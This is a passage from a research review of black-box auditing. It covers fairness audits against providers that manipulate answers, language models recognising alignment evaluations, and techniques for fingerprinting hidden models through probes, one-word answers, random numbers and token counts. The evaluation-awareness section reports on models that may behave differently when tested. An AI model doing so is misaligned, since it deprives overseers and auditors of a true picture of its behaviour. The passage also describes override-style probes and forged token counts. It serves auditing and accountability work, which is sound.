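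The guarantee is much weaker when the family of rules is large. If the lender could use any rule, its answers about 100 applicants would place no limits on how it treats the other 900. The definition also assumes that the lender will stand by its answers, so it offers no protection if customers get a different decision on an identical application.

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) deals with that kind of cheating. The auditor already knows some of the correct answers, for example from past loans whose outcomes are known. If a platform changes its answers to look fair, it may have to give more wrong ones. Suppose the auditor has 1,000 past cases from each group, and the platform hides a 20-point gap by approving 200 more people from group B. If most of those 200 defaulted, the platform will look suspiciously inaccurate. Hiding a two-point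 gap takes only 20 changed answers, which could pass as ordinary mistakes.

The auditor's knowledge has to be private. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues show that a platform can easily fool an auditor who relies on a public dataset, because it can work out in advance which answers will look both fair and accurate. They also use two standard datasets to test how much unfairness a platform can hide before the auditor detects it, so the method limits manipulation but does not rule it out.

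Cryptography can also keep the auditor's knowledge private. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) describes a method that lets the provider answer queries without learning what the auditor asked. The paper also reviews zero-knowledge proofs, which let a provider prove that a model meets a fairness standard without revealing the model. Both methods need the provider to run special software, so an outsider can't impose them on an unwilling provider.

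Language models raise a further difficulty because the model itself may recognise a test, even if nobody at the company intended it to. The UK AI Security Institute found that a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be under alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026; also covered in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026). Considering this possibility need not change the model's behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Anthropic linked such awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of its own audit transcripts for the model, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, but objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

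It isn't clear whether this affects bias audits. Karvonen and Marks found larger gaps with realistic prompts, as one would expect if models behave better when a prompt looks like a test. But the extra text could also have influenced the decisions directly, and comparing outcomes doesn't distinguish between the two. Either way, realistic prompts give a better estimate of what applicants will experience.

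### The case for looking inside

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit. This access lets auditors test the actual system, works for any type of model, and carries fewer risks than stronger access. The paper goes too far in saying that the results are guaranteed to reflect how the system behaves in practice, because a provider that recognises the auditors can answer them differently from other users.

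Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors need more than query access. With a model's weights and internal activity, auditors can search for failures more efficiently, study what causes them, and retrain the model to see what it can do. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see how the company built and deployed the system, through material such as training data, documentation and internal test results, which would help them decide what to test.

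Using internal access to open models, Karvonen and Marks found patterns of activity associated with race and gender and neutralised them while the models were making decisions. The hiring gaps usually fell below 1 point and always stayed below 2.5. The intervention also reduced the gap between candidates from different colleges, which is good evidence that the models had been inferring race from the college. A paired test alone could not have separated race from other things a college may signal, such as prestige.

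Each additional person with access to a model's weights makes a leak more likely, because weights are valuable and easy to copy. Access to training data may also expose personal information. Audits with deeper access take more time and expertise, and they require the company's permission. Casper and colleagues suggest reducing the security risks by having auditors work through restricted interfaces or in secure facilities, under legal agreements. An auditor who gets the weights must still check that customers receive answers from the same system, for example by rerunning a sample of real requests and comparing the results with the answers those customers received.

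## How can the model family be recognised from the answers?

An auditor can measure bias in a system's answers without knowing which model produced them. An outsider has to use the same kind of evidence to identify the model family. The obvious method is to ask the system which model it is.

### Asking the system what it is

Security testers use the term "banner grabbing" for asking a system to identify itself, after the short "banner" in which many network services state their software and version. The method works poorly on language models. When Pasquini and colleagues tried it, only a few models could name themselves or their maker, and most of those gave just a family name, such as Llama or Phi. One model, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, gave its exact version. Others named a competitor. Microsoft's Phi-3-mini identified itself as GPT-4, and Alibaba's Qwen2-7B answered "DeepMind", which is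 a Google company.

These mistakes usually come from training data. Many developers train on text that other models wrote, most often OpenAI's. If that text contains enough sentences like "I am ChatGPT", the new model will produce them as well.

A provider can also hide a model's name by putting a different one in the system prompt. In August 2026, an anonymous model called Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models through one API. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (Xi, 2026) reports that users tried about 300 times to make it reveal its identity and never got a credible answer. Six days after the launch, the Chinese company Z.ai announced that the model was its GLM-5.3-Flash. Xi adds that models from this family have called themselves Claude when running on people's own computers. Even a genuine screenshot of a chatbot naming its maker is therefore weak evidence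 of which model it runs on.

Wrong answers can still help identify a model if it gives them consistently. Phi-3-mini said it was GPT-4, while the larger Phi-3-medium models correctly said they were Phi, so asking a model what it is separates the two. Google's Gemma models declined to answer, with a sentence about protecting their "internal architecture" that no other model used. Pasquini and colleagues got the best results from "Who created you?", because system prompts changed the answer less than the answer to "What's your name?"

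### Eight probes and a trained classifier

Pasquini and colleagues' tool, LLMmap, uses such answers as clues without taking them literally. A good probe must get different answers from different models, but similar answers from the same model whatever its system prompt and sampling settings.

The team collected about 50 candidate probes and searched for the eight that worked best together. Harmful requests worked well because models word their refusals differently and a system prompt rarely changes the refusal. Questions such as "Is racism wrong?" also worked well because training gives each model a settled way of answering them. Other candidates mixed several languages or asked about the model's training data. Some probes that were weak on their own still improved the set because they gave a clear signal for certain models or set-ups.

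An embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers, converts each probe and its answer. A small neural network then uses all eight pairs to pick one of 42 versions. To train it, Pasquini and colleagues ran every model in 75 simulated applications with different temperatures, system prompts and frameworks such as RAG. They tested it on prompts and templates absent from its training data, which matters because an outsider won't know the target's prompt either. Accuracy was 90% with three probes and 95.3% with eight, then levelled off.

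The lowest score was about 85%, for Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct. The classifier often confused it with Smaug-Llama-3-70B, which Abacus.AI made by training the Llama model further. That mistake could matter to an attacker who needs the exact version, but not to someone who only wants the family, because both models have the same base.

### Recognising ordinary prose

Special probes aren't always necessary. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues trained a classifier to tell which of five chat services (ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini or DeepSeek) had written a text, such as a three-sentence joke. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Even a classifier based on ELMo, a language model from 2018, reached 90.8%, so the differences can't be very subtle.

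Some differences between model families are easy to see in their answers. In the published examples, ChatGPT starts answers with "Certainly!" or "Sure!", and Claude with "Based on the text provided" or "According to the text". ChatGPT uses more headings and bold type. It also tends to add background and broader topics, while Claude keeps to the main points.

Some of these clues are easier to remove than others. A provider can delete "Certainly!" and strip out bold type with a few lines of code. If a second model rewords every answer, most of the first model's characteristic phrases will probably disappear too, but its choice of what to include may remain. The second model would also add its own patterns, so the classifier could identify that model instead.

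Sun and colleagues ran the same test on four open families: Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral. Accuracy was 96.3% for the versions trained to follow instructions and 87.3% for their base versions. Training a model as an assistant seems to make it more distinctive, but the base models already differ considerably. However, choosing among four or five candidates is much easier than choosing among 42.

### Forty one-word answers

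Long answers contain many clues to the model family, but it can be hard to tell which ones led to an identification. *Forty Questions* (Parikh, 2026) avoids this problem by using one-word answers, which are easy to count.

A typical question is "Name a smell. Reply with one word only." The 96 questions cover subjects from birds to villains. Language models tend to give the same answers, but a model that gives an unusual answer is likely to repeat it. If most models answer "lavender" and one answers "petrichor" (the smell of rain on dry ground), that model will probably answer "petrichor" next time.

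Between July and October 2026, Parikh put the questions to 94 models, usually eight times each, at temperature 1 and with no system prompt. A model's profile is a count of the answers it gave to each question. To identify an unknown system, the method calculates a score for every model $m$ on the list:

$$\text{score}(m)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln\frac{n_i+0.1}{N_i+0.1\,V_i}$$

Here $k$ is the number of answers from the unknown system. For answer $i$, $n_i$ is how many times model $m$ gave the same answer to that question, $N_i$ is how many times it answered the question, and $V_i$ is the number of different answers across all the models, plus one. The fraction estimates how likely model $m$ is to give the unknown system's answer, and the method picks the model with the highest total.

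Suppose that $V_i$ is 5 for the question about smells, and that model A answered "petrichor" in 6 of its 8 tries while model B never did. If the unknown system answers "petrichor", the fraction is 6.1/8.5, or 0.72, for A and 0.1/8.5, or 0.012, for B. This answer favours A by 61 to 1. If the system then answers "heron" when asked to name a bird, as A did in 3 of 8 tries and B in 5, that answer favours B by 5.1 to 3.1. The combined odds for A fall to about 37 to 1.

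The added 0.1 is called a pseudocount. Without it, B's fraction would be zero, and a single unusual answer would rule B out no matter how well B fitted all the other answers.

Multiplying the odds in this way treats the answers as independent. Parikh notes that many of the questions carry similar information, so the answers aren't entirely independent. The odds can therefore be too extreme even when the ranking is right.

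To measure accuracy, Parikh held back two of each model's eight answers at a time and built the profiles from the other six. Random guessing would identify the right model 1.1% of the time.

| Questions, one answer each | Exact model | Family |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 28.1% | 39.9% |
| 10 | 54.5% | 63.6% |
| 20 | 78.2% | 84.9% |
| 40 | 92.5% | 96.0% |
| 96 | 98.4% | 100.0% |

Asking 20 questions twice gave 90.7% accuracy, slightly less than asking 40 questions once. Selecting the questions helps when there are few of them. Ten selected questions, asked twice, gave 81.1%, against 67.5% for ten random ones, though Parikh expects a smaller advantage with models outside the list. In a comparison using 40 answers, the scoring formula was right 92% of the time, while counting matches with each model's most common answers was right 76% of the time. Counting matches this way ignores rare answers,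 which are often the most revealing.

Parikh's family labels largely follow product names. Hermes 3, for example, has a different label from Llama, although its full name shows that it is based on Llama 3.1. The 96.0% in the family column therefore measures how often the method finds the right product line, and it would probably be lower if the task were to trace a renamed model to its base.

The answers in this test came from the same collection runs as the profiles. For a stricter test, Parikh queried ten of the models through another host, DeepInfra, under random code names, and recorded the method's guesses before looking at the key. The method identified all ten models with the full set of questions and eight with the best 20. Ten out of ten is encouraging but also consistent with a true accuracy as low as 69%.

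A system prompt makes identification harder. Parikh asked 14 models 31 questions, twice each, on a later day. The method identified the model correctly 98% of the time with no system prompt, 89% with "You are a helpful assistant." and 86% with "You are Ava, a friendly assistant." Across tests with different numbers of answers, these prompts lowered accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points. Asking each question four times raised accuracy to 94% with the first prompt and 91% with the second. Both prompts are only one sentence long, but a commercial product may have pages of instructions, which could change many more answers. For example, a bank's chatbot may refuse to name a poet.

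Adding a model to the method takes one round of questions and no retraining. A test costs cents, and anyone who doubts a result can look up the answers behind it. Parikh also used the method to audit 96 commercial endpoints, 92 of which answered like the advertised model.

### Asking for random numbers

When asked to choose at random, a language model tends to favour some options over others. *One Sequence Is Enough* (Meng, Sun et al., 2026) cites research showing that language models can understand a stated probability and still fail to sample from it. Models fail in different ways, so their supposedly random choices can identify them.

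The IRIS method prompts a model for coin draws, digits and short sequences. According to Parikh, it identifies 90% of answers correctly among 45 models after 16 queries. Bruckner's *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses ten tasks, such as naming a random number, in four languages. It mainly checks whether a system is the model it claims to be. Its equal error rate is 7.3%, meaning that at the threshold where the two error rates match, it rejects 7.3% of true claims and accepts the same share of false ones. It assigned models to the right family only 59.5% of the time, which suggests that confirming a suspected model is much easier than identifying one with no candidate in mind.

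FLIPS uses prompts that request random sequences of two symbols. Unlike the other methods, it treats the same model with two different system prompts as two separate targets. Parikh reports that it picked the right combination of model and system prompt from 237 candidates 96% of the time, although Meng and colleagues put its accuracy below 70% when it has only one answer. Sensitivity to the system prompt helps in recognising a particular product again, but it is a disadvantage for finding the family, because two products built on the same model should give the same result.

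Meng and colleagues get more information from a single answer by asking the model for 294 whole numbers between 1 and 355. They collected 5,036 answers from 51 models, using requests in Chinese, Japanese and English. One part of their classifier uses summary statistics, such as how often each number appears and how much neighbouring numbers differ, and the other learns how each number depends on those before it. The two parts together identified the model correctly 92.7% of the time from one answer and 97.1% from four.

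The second part adds little. A simple neural network that used only the summary statistics was 91.3% accurate, with only 11 fewer correct identifications out of 756. Most of the fingerprint seems to consist of fairly basic habits.

### Fitting the probe to the service

A request for 294 numbers would be unusual for an airline's customer service bot, and a filter might block it. *AdaptPrint* raises the same objection to other fixed probes. For example, a safety filter may catch LLMmap's attempts to override the system prompt, and a medical assistant may refuse a question about code.

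AdaptPrint instead works as follows:

1. A separate language model writes a question on the service's own subject. The question should have a fairly stable answer, but not one so obvious that every model would give it in the same words.
2. The outsider sends the question to the service and keeps the answer.
3. Each candidate model answers the same question, continues the service's answer, and responds to follow-up questions about it.
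4. The candidate whose responses are most similar to the service's is the best match.

The third step is meant to handle unknown system prompts. A long prompt may lead the service to give an answer that no candidate would give on its own. Adding that answer to the candidates' context brings their conditions closer to the service's. A small experiment with four open models supports the idea, since each model generally assigned higher probabilities to its own earlier answers than the other models did.

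Across 18 system prompts and 27 candidate models, AdaptPrint ranked the right model first 80.6% of the time and among the top five 92.1% of the time. The baseline method in the same test ranked it first only 48.1% of the time, so these were difficult conditions. That makes it hard to compare the methods by their headline figures:

| Method | What the outsider sends | Candidates | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
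| Pasquini and colleagues (LLMmap) | 8 crafted probes | 42 | 95.3% |
| Meng and colleagues | 1 request for 294 numbers | 51 | 92.7% |
| Parikh | 40 one-word questions | 94 | 92.5% |
| IRIS | 16 requests for random values | 45 | 90% |
| *AdaptPrint* | Questions on the service's subject | 27 | 80.6% |

LLMmap's figure covers many hidden system prompts, while Parikh's covers none. The lists of models also differ, and a model is harder to identify when the list includes many close relatives. Parikh's method is probably the most convenient for an ordinary API that accepts any question. AdaptPrint looks more promising for a specialised product with strict filters.

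### When the right answer isn't on the list

Most of these accuracy figures apply only when the true model is one of the candidates. If it isn't, Parikh's method assigns it to its nearest relative among them, and Parikh has not tested a way to reject the match. An outsider can reduce the risk of a false match by also checking how well the answers fit the top-ranked candidate. If the match is real, they should score about as well as new answers known to come from that candidate.

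Pasquini and colleagues found that the open-set version of LLMmap was right 91% of the time for models in its training data, and 81% of the time for models that were in its database of signatures but not in the training data. The second figure is more relevant to everyday use, because people will keep adding new models to the database. A separate classifier, which decides whether a model is missing from the database, was right about 82% of the time.

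A system may also contain more than one model. *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (Stan, 2026) reports that America.gov, the US government's chatbot, runs on both Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. On its launch day in September 2026, the site answered a question about the 2020 election, but within hours it began refusing political questions. A method that names a single model could not describe this system correctly. Probes on controversial subjects would also have given different results earlier and later that day, and the new refusals would have been better evidence about the site's rules than about either model.

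### Telling close versions apart

Versions within a family can be very hard to separate. Xi sent each of LLMmap's eight probes three times to GLM-5.3 and three times to GLM-5.3-Flash. In 14 of the 16 model-probe pairs, the answer changed when the probe was repeated. The refusals and the format of the answers did not distinguish the two versions, and both called themselves "GLM by Z.ai". The Flash version gave the size of its context window (the amount of text it can handle at once) as 128,000 tokens, when the real figure was 1,310,720.

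Xi concludes that this kind of fingerprinting fails on new models outside its training data. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because Xi used LLMmap's probes but not its classifier, which predates these models. A classifier trained on both GLM versions might find patterns that a reader would miss. LLMmap did learn to separate two versions of Phi-3-medium with different context windows, achieving at least 95% accuracy on each. But someone would have to collect the training data first, and by then the developer may have released another version.

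The probes found the right family, but only because the models named it. Users who tried to identify Ox Alpha from what it knew also got the family right and the version wrong, because its knowledge suggested GLM-5, the older base model, rather than the 5.3 line. Parikh found the same tendency on a larger scale. With all 96 questions, every remaining mistake confused one model with another that had the same family label.

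A setting can also make one version of a model look like another. Parikh found that Kimi K2.5, which normally reasons before it answers, resembles its predecessor Kimi K2 when reasoning is switched off. An outsider who sees K2-like answers therefore can't tell from them alone whether the provider is running the older model or the newer one with reasoning off.

### Likeness and descent

Similar answers can be evidence that one model descends from another, as with Writer's Palmyra X5 and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B. Writer sells Palmyra X5 under its own brand and has not disclosed which base model, if any, it used. On Parikh's questions, each of the two models is the other's closest match. Palmyra's answers to a question are on average about ten times as likely under Qwen's profile as under the next closest model's, a lead of 2.3 nats (natural logarithm units) per question. Bruckner, using different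 probes, found the two models' answers about as similar as two halves of one model's answers.

This is strong evidence that the models answer alike. The simplest explanation is that Writer built Palmyra X5 on Qwen3, but the answers don't prove it. Writer could have trained a different base model on Qwen's outputs, or the two models could have been trained on much of the same text. OpenRouter's billing also shows 243 input tokens for a one-line question to Palmyra X5, so hidden instructions may be affecting its answers. A shared tokenizer would be further evidence that Palmyra X5 was built on Qwen3, because training on another model's outputs would not normally change the tokenizer.

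Writer's technical report on Palmyra X6 names GLM-5.2 as the base. Even if the previous model, Palmyra X5, does descend from Qwen3, its origin would not establish that of X6.

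## What do identifiers, token counts and published settings give away?

When two models give similar answers, as Palmyra X5 and Qwen3 do, metadata can sometimes show whether they are related. A developer linked Cursor's Composer 2 to another model just by reading a model name. Outsiders had to combine published settings with returned token counts to identify the anonymous model Ox Alpha.

### The name in Cursor's traffic

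Cursor launched Composer 2 on March 19, 2026, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). The identifier that the developer Fynn found in its traffic reads in full:

`accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast`

Anysphere is the company that makes Cursor. The model name at the end breaks down as follows:

| Part | Likely meaning |
| --- | --- |
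| kimi-k2p5 | Kimi K2.5, with "p" for the decimal point |
| rl | Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards |
| 0317 | March 17 |
| s515 | An experiment number or a training step |
| fast | The faster of two variants |

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* confirms the first two parts. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* reports that Cursor sells a faster variant at three times the price and makes it the default. The meanings of the other two parts are guesses. The blog WhyOps takes "0317" to be a training date, which fits a launch two days later, and "s515" to be an internal experiment number.

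VentureBeat quotes Fynn's conclusion: "So composer 2 is just Kimi K2.5 with RL." The identifier supports this conclusion, but the conclusion leaves out a large part of the training. Before the reinforcement learning, Cursor continued Kimi's pretraining on a large collection of data, most of it code. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 went into the base model. If so, Cursor used about three times as much computing power for further training as Moonshot had used for Kimi K2.5, which nobody could have worked out from the identifier.

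The name also didn't show whether Cursor had permission. Moonshot confirmed that Cursor had used its model as the foundation, through an authorised commercial partnership with Fireworks AI, a model-hosting company. Kimi K2.5's licence allows commercial use, but VentureBeat notes that Cursor may not have met its attribution requirements at first. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger called it "a miss" not to have mentioned Kimi from the start.

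Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model, Composer 1.5, and soon blocked it for Composer 2 as well. Cursor could also have renamed the model before launch. An identifier is therefore excellent evidence when present, but its absence means very little. Token counts are harder to disguise. BestHub's *Is Cursor’s Composer 2 Powered by Kimi?* reports that Moonshot staff tested Composer 2's tokenizer and found it identical to Kimi's, although the report is a weaker source than Cursor's confirmation.

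### Narrowing the list for Ox Alpha

Ox Alpha was free and accepted text, images and video when it launched on August 20, 2026. Its users had a practical reason to want to know who ran it, because a provider's terms determine how long it keeps the data they send.

Xi audited the model in four stages, starting with the settings that OpenRouter had published at launch. Xi recommends taking these from archived copies of the model's page, because settings can change between a preview and the final version. Ox Alpha, the preview, had a context window of 1,048,576 tokens, but the final version has a window of 1,310,720.

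In the next stage, Xi compared Ox Alpha's settings with all 422 entries in OpenRouter's catalogue on August 23:

| Requirement added | Entries left |
| --- | --- |
| None | 422 |
| Context window of 1,048,576 tokens | 48 |
| Maximum output of 131,072 tokens | 6 |
| Reasoning always on, with maximum effort by default | 3 |
| Text, image and video input | 1 |

Xi kept the six entries as the main pool because a stricter filter could have removed the right family. The three entries in the next row seem to be Ox Alpha itself, GLM-5.3 and one called "glm-latest".

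Xi describes the last row as a unique match, but the entry left there is probably Ox Alpha's own. GLM-5.3 was not listed as accepting video input, so it could not have passed the last filter. The only other entries with the same output limit and reasoning settings were both from the GLM line, which was the useful clue.

This stage depends on the developer publishing truthful settings. Xi checked this for ten earlier anonymous models whose identities are now known. Seven had launch settings that matched the official specifications, and two had context windows that differed by 0.1%. The tenth, Polaris Alpha, was listed with a context window of 262,144 tokens, while the official figure for GPT-5.1, the model behind it, was 400,000. None of the ten records pointed to the wrong developer. However, most of them already revealed the model's name, so the check shows that published settings are usually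 accurate but not that they are enough to identify a model.

Common settings do little to identify a model. Xi declined to name a candidate for Aurora, an anonymous model with a context window of 128,000 tokens, because so many models had the same window.

### How the tokenizer test works

In *Identifying Pony Alpha*, davedean (2026) points out that a developer can publish any settings it likes, but can't easily hide its tokenizer and rarely changes it. The post describes a tokenizer check on an earlier anonymous model, which turned out to be GLM-5.

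For the test, an outsider sends the same text to two endpoints and compares the number of input tokens that each reports. Each count covers the outsider's text and any hidden text that the provider puts in front of it. Let $T(u)$ be the number of tokens in the outsider's text, and let $h_1$ and $h_2$ be the numbers of hidden tokens at the two endpoints. If both endpoints use the same tokenizer, then

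$$(h_1+T(u))-(h_2+T(u))=h_1-h_2$$

The outsider's text cancels out, so the gap is the same for every text, long or short. Xi found a gap of exactly 75 tokens between Ox Alpha and GLM-5.3 on three short questions, a long Chinese text and a long English one. On August 27, after the developer had named the model, Xi sent four of these texts to the public version, GLM-5.3-Flash, and compared the counts with the earlier ones:

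| Text | Ox Alpha | GLM-5.3-Flash | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short question in Chinese | 102 | 27 | 75 |
| Short question in English | 102 | 27 | 75 |
| Long Chinese text | 198 | 123 | 75 |
| Long English text | 197 | 122 | 75 |

The gap means that Ox Alpha's hidden text was 75 tokens longer than GLM-5.3-Flash's. It doesn't reveal the full length of either text, or any of the words. Seventy-five tokens is enough for a few sentences, and I suspect the extra text was an instruction to keep the developer's name secret, since the public version called itself GLM when Xi asked and Ox Alpha never did.

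The calculation works only if the hidden text stays the same and the provider reports its counts honestly. A fixed marker must also separate the hidden text from the outsider's text, because a tokenizer might otherwise join characters from both into one token. These conditions don't always hold. In a separate run, Ox Alpha reported 105 tokens and then 20 for the same text, so Xi left that text out of the comparison.

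Short texts alone would have misled Xi. Three unrelated models also had a constant or nearly constant gap on the three short questions, but not on the full set of 20 texts:

| Compared with Ox Alpha | Gap on short questions | Gap on all texts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 | 75 | 75 |
| Step 3.7 Flash | 75 | 69 to 77 |
| Hy3 | 72 | 68 to 77 |
| Kimi K3 | 2 or 4 | −1 to 5 |

Short questions contain few words, most of them common, and different tokenizers often split common words into the same number of pieces. If two tokenizers gave different counts for one word in 30, their counts would match on every word of three five-word questions about 60% of the time, but on every word of a 100-word text only about 3% of the time.

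Kimi K3 is a false match only because Xi allowed the gap on short questions to vary by up to two tokens, but requiring an identical gap would still have left two false matches. With the long texts included, Xi's test accepted the two GLM models and rejected all six unrelated models in the archive.

### What Xi had and had not predicted

On August 26, Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, revealed that Ox Alpha was GLM-5.3-Flash and released the model's weights (TechNode, *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights*, 2026). Xi's measurements from August 23 had pointed to the right developer and to the GLM-5.3 line. The token counts could not distinguish GLM-5.3 from GLM-5.2, since both had a gap of 75, so Xi inferred the version from the published settings. The fourth stage, which tested the model's behaviour, added little beyond image and video handling and reasoning controls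 that fitted a GLM model.

Xi had not predicted that the model would be a "Flash" variant or have a new architecture. GLM-5.3-Flash has 320 billion parameters and uses 18 billion of them for each token, compared with 744 billion and 40 billion for GLM-5.2. Raschka's *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes* also describes a different mix of attention layers, the parts of a model that relate each token to earlier ones. A developer can change the parameter counts and attention layers while keeping the same tokenizer. Z.ai's *Introducing GLM-5.3-Flash* adds that the preview ran entirely on Chinese AI chips, which token counts could not have revealed either.

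Xi did not publish the prediction before the announcement. The evidence for it is a set of dated files Xi kept, which Xi accepts is weaker than a public, timestamped prediction. But other people had reached the same conclusion about the developer. A community investigation with over 600 requests was the first to report the constant gap. *What we know about preview model Ox Alpha*, a newsletter article from before the announcement, also cited matching token counts as evidence for Zhipu and mismatched ones as evidence against DeepSeek.

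It is less clear how often the full method would work, because its only complete blind test was on Ox Alpha. Xi also tried it on Big Pickle, an anonymous model on the coding service OpenCode Zen, but could not get usable token counts. Xi guessed, with low-to-medium confidence, that the model was GLM-5 or GLM-5.1 because its context window was 200,000 tokens. Big Pickle was still anonymous in late August 2026, after more than eight months, so the guess could not be checked.

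A dishonest provider could also defeat the tokenizer test by reporting false counts. Xi simulated this with a proxy that sent requests to a Kimi model but reported the counts GLM-5.3 would have given. The gap was zero on every text, so the test matched the model to GLM-5.3. The substitution was detectable only because the model called itself Kimi when Xi asked. A provider can prevent a model from identifying itself, as the Ox Alpha case had already shown, so a careful forger might have passed both checks.

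### Related models that fail the test

Xi used token counts to look for one model's close relatives. In *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage*, Chen (2026) tested whether token counts can show more generally that two models belong to the same family. Chen compared 24 pairs of endpoints on OpenRouter. In half of the pairs, both models belonged to the same family, judging by their public names. Chen sent each pair 30 texts, including Chinese, computer code, emoji and web addresses, and repeated the set three times.

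Chen scored each pair by the share of texts that had its most common gap, so the gap did not have to be identical on every text. If 24 of the 30 texts had a gap of 75, the score would be 0.8.

Chen used 12 of the pairs to choose a threshold and fixed it before testing the other 12. In the first 12, pairs from the same family scored between 0.79 and 1.00 on average, and unrelated pairs scored between 0.27 and 0.53, so a threshold of 0.725 separated them without a mistake.

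The results on the other 12 pairs were much worse:

| | Same family | Different families |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pairs planned | 6 | 6 |
| Pairs with enough data | 4 | 2 |
| Classified correctly | 2 | 2 |

Chen excluded half of the pairs because of missing data. Several endpoints limited how many requests Chen's account could make, one pair was unavailable under the account's data policy, and Gemini endpoints returned answers without token counts. Excluding these pairs instead of treating them as mismatches seems right, since a missing count provides no evidence about the tokenizer.

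Only four pairs from the same family were usable, so the 95% interval for the share the test detects runs from 15% to 85%. The test rejected both unrelated pairs, but two pairs are far too few to show that false matches are rare.

The two missed pairs were Qwen3.8 Flash with Qwen3.8 27B, which scored 0.54, and two versions of DeepSeek V4, which scored 0.43. Chen suggests that the developer may have changed the tokenizer between versions, or that the endpoints may have used different chat templates (the markers and formatting that surround each message). Chen also lists hidden instructions, the handling of multimodal requests, and routing as possible causes. The data don't show which was responsible. One pair of Qwen3 models scored 0.67 on one repeat and 1.00 on another with the same texts, so serving conditions can clearly affect the score.

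Chen's results don't contradict Xi's identification of Ox Alpha. One of Chen's pairs, GLM-5.3-Flash and GLM-5.2, scored a perfect 1.00. But three of the six related pairs used to set the threshold scored below 1, so Xi's stricter rule would probably have rejected them.

Together, the two studies suggest that a constant gap across long and varied texts is strong evidence that two models share a tokenizer, while a varying gap is only weak evidence that they are unrelated. A shared tokenizer doesn't prove descent, because a developer can train a new model from scratch with an existing tokenizer. An outsider could run the test on Palmyra X5 and Qwen3 even if Palmyra's input includes fixed hidden text, because that text would change the size of the gap without making it vary.

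### Hidden instructions on the bill

Comparing two endpoints gives only the difference between their hidden texts. To estimate the total at one endpoint, an outsider can send a very short message and look at the bill. Parikh asked models on OpenRouter "What is today's date?" without a system prompt, and recorded how many input tokens OpenRouter billed:

| Model | Billed input tokens |
| --- | --- |
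| GPT-4o | 12 |
| Kimi K3 | 90 to 93 |
| MiniMax M3 | 181 |
| Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 | 211 |
| Palmyra X5 | 243 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1,247 |

A four-word question came to 1,247 input tokens on Grok 4.7 and 12 on GPT-4o. Tokenizers differ, so GPT-4o's count is only a rough baseline, but no ordinary tokenizer would turn four words into 1,247 tokens. Grok 4.7's input must have included about 1,235 tokens of something else, or roughly 900 words if it was English prose.

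Every message that Parikh sent to Grok 4.7 had the same surplus of input tokens. The model's reasoning can't explain the surplus, because OpenRouter billed reasoning separately as output, and reasoning varied from 29 to 498 tokens while the surplus stayed fixed. From the second call on, 1,152 of the input tokens came from a cache, a store of text that the system has already processed, so the hidden text was the same each time. Its content is unknown, and because the calls went through OpenRouter, Parikh could not tell whether OpenRouter or Grok's developer, xAI, had added it.

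Billed token counts can also reveal differences between providers that serve the same open model. Parikh compared 95 endpoints with others that advertised the same model and found 19 with higher input token counts for the same message. Fifteen of the 19 still answered like the advertised model, so a higher count usually indicates added text or a different chat template rather than a different model. Parikh also cites *AgentProv*, which studied 75 endpoints for open models and found that 44% had token counts that did not fit the official chat template.

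Sending a system prompt can sometimes reveal what kind of text a provider has added. One endpoint for Kimi K2.5 normally billed 19 tokens more than other endpoints for that model, but only one more when Parikh included a system prompt. The provider had probably set a default system prompt, which Parikh's replaced. At an endpoint for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 79 extra tokens remained even with a system prompt, so customers could not remove the added text by sending their own.

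A low billed token count doesn't show that nothing was added to the prompt. GPT-5, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5 all gave the correct date in both of Parikh's tries, although OpenRouter billed only 11 input tokens for the question. Muse Spark 1.3 did the same with 12. A model that receives no information about the date can only guess it, so these five must have received it in some way that did not appear on the bill. OpenRouter also billed 11 tokens for GPT-5.6 and the GPT-6 models, which could not give the date. Token counts alone could not have separated the two groups. Parikh found the difference by asking for a fact that a model could only guess unless someone had just supplied it.

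## What do probabilities and response times reveal about the architecture?

To learn about features of a model's network, such as its size or how its layers work, outsiders have used the probabilities that come with an answer and the time the answer takes. Token counts can show that two models share a tokenizer, but they reveal nothing about the network.

*Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (Oh, Augustin and colleagues, 2017) started this line of research with 10,000 small networks that read handwritten digits and differed in 12 traits, such as the number of layers and the training algorithm. Another network learned to predict these traits from the probabilities a classifier gave for 100 images. It was right 73.4% of the time on average, compared with 34.9% for guessing. Its accuracy fell to 39.5% when it saw only each classifier's top digit. It still reached 69.7% with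 a ranking of all ten digits and no probabilities, so most of the useful information was in the order of the lower-ranked digits.

The method needs thousands of comparison models trained on the same data as the target. *DREAM* (2023) removes the need for the same data, but the comparison models must still be trained, and nobody can afford to train thousands of large language models to study one. Researchers have instead exploited a final step that nearly all language models share.

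### Counting dimensions

A language model converts the text so far into a list of $d$ numbers, the hidden vector $h$. The length of this list, $d$, is the model's width. The last step multiplies the hidden vector by a matrix $W$ that has one row per token:

$$z=Wh$$

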